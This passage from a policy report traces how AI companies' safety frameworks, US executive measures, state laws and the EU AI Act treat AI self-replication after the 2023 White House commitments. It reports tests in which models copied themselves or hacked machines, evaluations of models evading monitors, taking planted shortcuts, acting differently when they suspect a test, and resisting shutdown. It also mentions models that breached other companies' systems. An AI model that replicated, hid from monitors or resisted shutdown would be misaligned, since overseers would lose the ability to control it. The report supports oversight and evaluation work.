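- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- significant help for better-equipped groups in making new kinds of weapons, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19
- opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets
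- automated research and development in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself

Anthropic's working test for the last of these is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company focused on AI research because models are probably strongest there, their ability is easier to assess than in other fields, and faster AI progress could quickly bring on the other threats.

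The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. The original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following on its own. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promised to delay if it had a clear lead, or if all its competitors had strong safety measures and it did not. So even if Anthropic had kept replication as a threshold, crossing it in 2026 would not have led to an unconditional pause.

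Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover at least the four threats above, and the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour. The reports cover all publicly deployed models and any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic may include replication as evidence of autonomy or as a separate threat, but the policy requires neither.

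By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had revised version 3.0 four times, reaching version 3.4. In May it changed, among other things, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to its page of policy updates.

### Google DeepMind and the other large developers

Google DeepMind dropped its 2024 threshold for a model that could sustain copies of itself in the first revisions of its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) announced an update on 22 September that sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance. The update also added a level for harmful manipulation and dealt more fully with models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. Resistance to shutdown is one reason to worry about replication, but a model can resist shutdown without copying itself. In April 2026 the company added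 a new kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains.

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had no comparable thresholds to drop. Each published its first frontier safety framework in February 2025, and none of the three frameworks made replication a category. Microsoft's came nearest with "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks without human help, including AI research. Amazon's included automated AI research. Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. This fits Meta's 2024 statement to Transformer that it treated autonomous cyber abilities as a possible precursor of replication.

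| Company | Policy and edition | Status of replication | Closest category or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Research Category with no threshold | AI self-improvement and cybersecurity |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | No threshold | Automated research and high-stakes sabotage |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | No level of its own | Machine-learning research and resistance to human control |
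| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | No category of its own | Advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | No category of its own | Automated AI research |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | No category of its own | Cybersecurity |

Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 editions are only a partial guide to what applied in late 2026. They show that the large developers had mostly settled on biology, cyber and some form of AI research or autonomy as the risk areas to cover within two years of promising to give self-replication significant attention.

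### Replication in OpenAI's 2026 system cards

OpenAI organises its reports on dangerous capabilities by Tracked Category. The capability assessment in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sections for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but none for replication. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card under the same three categories in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

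OpenAI may still have run a replication test. Each of the three parts includes assessments that OpenAI calls informational, and some of these could involve skills that a model would need to copy itself. OpenAI may also have run tests that it did not publish, as its framework allows for a Research Category. But the capability assessments have no heading for an equivalent of GPT-4o's 0% on ARA tasks.

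Biology gets far more space, taking up pages 7 to 22, according to Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one evaluation, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another tested whether it could invent new methods in computational biology. An outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, including changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms.

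The laboratory test partly resembles a replication test because the model has to complete a long series of steps without help. OpenAI is evidently willing to run elaborate tests of autonomous work when it has a threshold to check. Its framework gives it a reason to do so for biology, but no similar reason for replication.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI now publishes much more about what models do unasked. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapters on alignment and monitorability (how well people can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions) fill about 50 pages. They cover whether Astra obeys restrictions, whether it uses forbidden shortcuts that researchers plant in difficult hacking problems, and whether it behaves differently when it suspects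 a test. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested Astra's alignment.

The section on evading monitors alone is about 12 pages long. Evading monitors matters for replication because a model that cannot avoid notice will not keep unauthorised copies running for long. These tests also cover propensity, which a test that instructs the model to replicate does not. OpenAI published much more evidence about loss of control in 2026 than in 2023, though less of it was about copying.

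Later in September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. In earlier replication tests, models had struggled to keep an agent running. OpenAI now sold agents that ran continuously, on its own computers and with its permission.

### The argument over dropping replication

The best case for dropping the threshold is that replication depends on broader skills that companies already test for. To spread, a model has to write and repair software, work through long tasks, and either hack into machines or pay for them. A model that is bad at these things will not replicate for long, while one that is very good at them has to be restricted anyway, because the same skills can do harm in many ways that don't involve replication. A separate replication threshold would then add work without changing any decision.

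Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. A model with either ability would very likely manage the break-ins in Palisade's tests, which used planted flaws. OpenAI had already applied its strictest security controls to Astra because of the model's cyber abilities, so a high replication score could hardly have made them stricter.

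Testing for automated AI research is a much worse substitute for testing self-replication. Anthropic's working threshold is a model that doubles the pace of AI progress. The small open models that copied themselves in the Fudan and Palisade tests were nowhere near that, so a company that tested only for automated research would have had no warning of simple self-replication.

Anthropic could reply that simple copying does not need a warning, which is close to the reason it gave in 2024. A model that can earn enough to cover its own costs and survive determined attempts to remove it would be far more dangerous, and would probably also be very good at hacking or research. But that last point is a prediction about the order in which abilities will develop. Cyber and research tests also leave out some of the skills involved, such as earning a steady income or passing a bank's identity checks.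 Repeating the UK institute's RepliBench would show when models gained those skills, which a coding score would not.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's change. He thought OpenAI should track autonomy at the top level, and that a company was doomed if it defended only against "moves I can lay out in detail", especially with autonomous replication. His point has force because nobody can list everything that many uncontrolled copies might do. However, OpenAI has to decide which tests can delay a release, and it is hard to choose a level for a threshold with no clear route to harm. Anthropic, for example, picked a level in 2023 and disowned it 13 months later.

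*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was milder in its reaction. It supported the new Research Categories, including ARA, and expressed more concern that models might undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice.

*Live in the Future* accused both companies, more angrily than other critics did, of loosening their rules as models became able to replicate. It presented their policy changes alongside the rise in Palisade's success rates. The corrected dates weaken the accusation. Anthropic demoted replication almost 19 months before Palisade published, and OpenAI did so about a year before. Both changes came before the release of Claude Opus 4, the older Anthropic model in that comparison, so neither company was responding to the success rates in the article.

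A better criticism is that neither company restored the threshold after those results. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that ARA could become a Tracked Category as understanding of the threat improved. Since then, Palisade has published its results and Anthropic's own researchers have warned about small open models. The companies could answer that Palisade's result belongs under cybersecurity and that small open models are not theirs to restrict. Both answers are fair, but together they leave replication without a place in either company's main safety policy.

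*Live in the Future* also argued that the skills that make a model commercially valuable also let it replicate, so a company cannot sell those skills without enabling replication. This was a criticism of the companies' incentives, but it also supports the companies' argument that replication follows from general ability. If that is right, a replication threshold would eventually stop almost every strong model, and companies would face great pressure to weaken or abandon it.

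The commitments never required a threshold, and a company without one could still run a fixed set of replication tasks on each major model and publish the results, which would let outsiders follow the trend. *Live in the Future* proposed making such reports compulsory for models above a certain size, with independent verification. GovAI notes that company policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators may therefore be more likely to overlook a subject that companies leave out of their policies.

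Anthropic's October 2026 study shows that the company still considers replication worth researching, but the study's agents ran on other developers' models, so it does not replace a published result on Claude.

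## Whether the commitments still apply, 2025 and 2026

The commitments did not expire when President Biden left office in January 2025, because the companies had written that they intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. If no such regulations had taken effect, the commitments still required OpenAI to give self-replication significant attention in its red-teaming for GPT-6.2 in November 2026 and to disclose its procedures.

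### What signatories have said since January 2025

Anthropic has taken the clearest public position. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, found that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them.

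By 28 August 2025 Anthropic was again listing the commitments on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. They were among eight sets of voluntary commitments that the company said it was "meeting and working towards". This is good evidence that Anthropic considered itself bound by them seven months after the change of president.

The hub is weaker evidence that the commitments still shaped Anthropic's testing. Most of its descriptions of practices end with a list of related commitments, but no list includes the 2023 White House commitments. Its passage on risk assessment refers instead to a G7 code of conduct and two agreements from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic added newer agreements to these lists but still did not connect any practice to the 2023 commitments. Both editions mention that the company studies "autonomous capabilities",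 but neither mentions self-replication.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, one of the Seoul agreements, probably explain much of this. All seven original signatories of the White House commitments joined them. The Seoul text repeats the eight White House headings almost word for word and adds a promise to publish thresholds for severe risks, but it omits the list of five red-teaming subjects, which included self-replication. A company could therefore replace the older commitments with the newer ones, keep nearly all the same promises, and no longer have a written reason to test whether its models can copy themselves.

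The other signatories have said less. Amazon answered the Brennan Center's questions about the commitments in late January 2025, days after President Trump took office, so it evidently still thought the questions deserved a reply. No signatory appears to have said publicly that the commitments have lapsed. The AGORA database still lists *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as enacted, but lists Executive Order 14110 as defunct. This reflects the fact that a president can revoke an order but not a company's promise. The "enacted" label does not show that any company is keeping its promise.

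### From a safety institute to a standards centre

The new administration kept the government's testing body but changed its name and purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated under the guise of national security. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

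Biden's October 2024 memorandum had included system autonomy in the equivalent list. The words "such as" allow for other subjects, and the Fudan team had already reported that open models could copy themselves, so an interested official could have called self-replication demonstrable. But a small agency usually begins with the risks its minister has named.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, similarly recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan also recommended a research programme on interpretability and on methods for controlling AI systems, partly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. Better control methods would help to stop a model from copying itself, but the plan did not call for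 tests of whether models can do this.

CAISI's access to models nevertheless grew. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directions. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none.

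These arrangements are better suited to a serious replication test than the limited access ARC had to GPT-4. CAISI can examine a model without its usual refusals, in a classified environment if necessary, with experts from several agencies. The agreements also helped Google and Microsoft keep their promise to share information with the government. Wang and colleagues had found lasting arrangements for this only at OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement does not mention self-replication, but CAISI may have tested for it without saying so.

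CAISI has since changed its name again. At the end of September 2026, Trump announced that the government would call artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 description of the centre's work with few changes apart from the name. It still lists the demonstrable risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, although the new name refers to superintelligence.

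### The executive measures of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the administration's most direct measure on frontier models. It told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

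The White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention self-replication, autonomy or biological weapons. A model that could break into computers and spread across them, as in Palisade's tests, might well reach a cyber threshold. A model that was mediocre at hacking might not, even if it could replicate by earning money and renting servers.

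The order treats AI as a tool that people use. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. That wording describes a criminal who tells an agent to keep spreading. If a model spread without instructions, prosecutors would first have to work out whether anyone had committed a crime.

Officials finished the details of the framework in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) described it as a set of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. The administration briefed a few large companies but decided not to publish the framework, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) later reported that it was still secret.

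Some of the framework's reported contents would matter for self-replication. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and that companies should submit versions that are nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model avoids the main weakness of the GPT-4 test, but the government may first see a model after its developer has used it internally for months. Employees' access would reportedly be limited during the review, which suggests that officials had considered internal use, though the limits would come late.

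The restriction to closed models is a larger gap. In published tests, only open models have copied their own weights. Testing open models doesn't require the developer's cooperation, and CAISI has already assessed GLM-5.2, the open model that directed the worm in Anthropic's October 2026 study. Under the framework, though, such tests may come only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

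| Federal measure | Cyber | Biological and chemical weapons | Autonomy or self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement creating CAISI, June 2025 | Named | Named | Not named |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Named | Named, with radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Not named for testing, but research on control recommended |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The only subject of the benchmark | Not named | Not named |
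| CAISI's page under its new name, late 2026 | Named | Named | Not named |

Neither the order nor the framework is a regulation in the ordinary sense. The order states that it creates no licensing or permit requirement, and companies choose whether to take part. In practice, the government has used stronger pressure. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026, and that Anthropic restored global access to one of them, Fable 5, two weeks later. Two days after that report, *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company held daily technical talks about its release.

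The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" on developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, companies face government control over releases, but the known test concerns hacking, so a company could pass it without anyone in government asking about self-replication.

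Outsiders also cannot check what the benchmark measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposed that government-funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the standard. That would make errors easier to catch, though it would not add subjects to the benchmark.

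Trump has shown little interest in binding rules. Asked in September 2026 whether AI needed regulation, he said there should be "tremendous self-regulation" and mentioned the Justice Department and the FBI as a way to deal with wrongdoing. *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"* (Ruiz, 2026) reports that company chief executives signed another safety pledge at about the same time. A new pledge cannot satisfy a clause that requires regulations.

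### California, New York and Illinois

States have come closer to replacing the commitments than the federal government has. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

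SB 53 names loss of control but not self-replication. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things in that incident, such as giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Self-replication would meet this definition if the developer could not shut down the copies and the harm was large enough.

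The California law also requires the framework to cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It therefore goes further on loss of control than the July 2023 White House commitments, which required red-teaming only for public releases.

The law requires less on self-replication than the commitments did. It prescribes no tests, so a company decides which abilities could lead to catastrophe and how to assess them. If it concludes that self-replication would not cause harm on that scale, it can leave the subject out of its framework. But a company that includes a replication test in its framework has to carry it out, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Under the commitments, a company could abandon a test without penalty.

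SB 53 has already affected what companies write. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other rules. The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation, and "AI sabotage and loss of control". Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. OpenAI also has separate compliance and voluntary documents, and both companies address loss of control more directly in the compliance document. Neither company's voluntary policy has a replication threshold, so the law now gives them a stronger reason than their own policies do to consider how a model might escape.

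New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have required companies to describe tests of whether a model could evade its developer's control. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's SB 53, with largely the same definition of catastrophic risk. The act does not mention self-replication, and like SB 53 it relies on companies' own frameworks. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reporting would be valuable if a model were copying itself, because it could make more copies each day.

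Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The July 2023 commitments included no such audits. An auditor can check whether a company followed its published procedures, but will have nothing to check on self-replication if those procedures do not mention it.

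The administration could still try to block state laws. In December 2025 it was seeking a way for federal policy to override them and considering a national disclosure standard. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the June 2026 order addressed neither. If Congress or a court overrode SB 53 without replacing it, any claim that California law had superseded the commitments would no longer hold.

### The European Union's list

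The clearest successor to the line on self-replication is in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, lists possible systemic risks, including weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use and the control of physical systems, bias, and "risks from models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'". The wording and order are so close to the July 2023 commitments that the drafters almost certainly used the commitments as a source. They also added the risk of models training other models.

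A recital explains a law but does not create duties by itself. However, the act's binding text requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. It requires companies to assess four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also lists self-replication among the model capabilities that companies should consider when identifying risks. The act's duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, and it lets the European Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still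 applies to models it offers in the EU.

The code therefore requires companies to test for loss of control and at least consider self-replication. It requires less public disclosure than the commitments called for. Companies send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and need to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office might therefore learn that a model can copy itself, while the American public might never be told.

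### Have newer rules superseded the commitments?

People who consider the commitments obsolete can point out that the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations, and that some binding obligations now exist. California law requires the largest signatories to publish frameworks, and European law requires them to evaluate their models. Both laws carry penalties. It seems unreasonable to hold a company to a vague promise from 2023 when it has clearer legal duties on the same broad subject. The administration that requested the promise has also left office, and its successor has rejected much of its approach.

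The last point is the weakest, because the text describes what "companies" commit to and does not make the promise conditional on who is president. The companies also announced the promise to the public, who had as much reason as the White House to rely on it.

The argument that newer law has replaced the commitments depends on what "substantially the same issues" means. The commitments cover eight subjects, including red-teaming, watermarking, and building AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. No regulation is likely to require the last of these, so if regulation had to cover every subject, the commitments would be permanent. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that. It is more sensible to ask whether a regulation has replaced the commitment on each subject.

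On that approach, SB 53 can reasonably be said to have replaced the promise to publish safety reports, at least for the large developers it covers. The case is much weaker for self-replication. The commitments named the ability itself, while American law deals with the result, a model outside its developer's control, and lets companies decide whether to test for the ability. One could argue that "substantially" allows for such differences, and that a company taking loss of control seriously would test for replication anyway. The published record since 2025 gives little support for the second point, because OpenAI's system cards have had no replication section while its legal framework has covered loss of control.

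European law matches the subject far better, but whether it counts depends on whose regulations the companies meant. The preamble discusses laws and executive action "at home" and treats work with allies as a separate effort, so American regulation is the more natural reading. A signatory that cited the EU rules to argue that its commitment had ended would also have to explain what protected Americans when it released a model only in the United States.

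The case that something has replaced the commitments is weakest for smaller signatories. Stability and Cohere, for example, are well below California's revenue threshold. For companies like these, the September 2023 promise may be the only American text that mentions self-replication, although it applies only "where relevant" to their models.

Congress could settle the matter with a law such as the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in 2026, which would give a civilian agency oversight of frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that such work should happen "where it can be seen and questioned". Unless a federal law of this kind takes effect, the companies' own wording is a reason to treat the promise on self-replication as still in force in the United States, although the word "intend" leaves them free to change their minds. A company that has changed its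 mind should say so publicly, just as Anthropic publicly confirmed that it had not.
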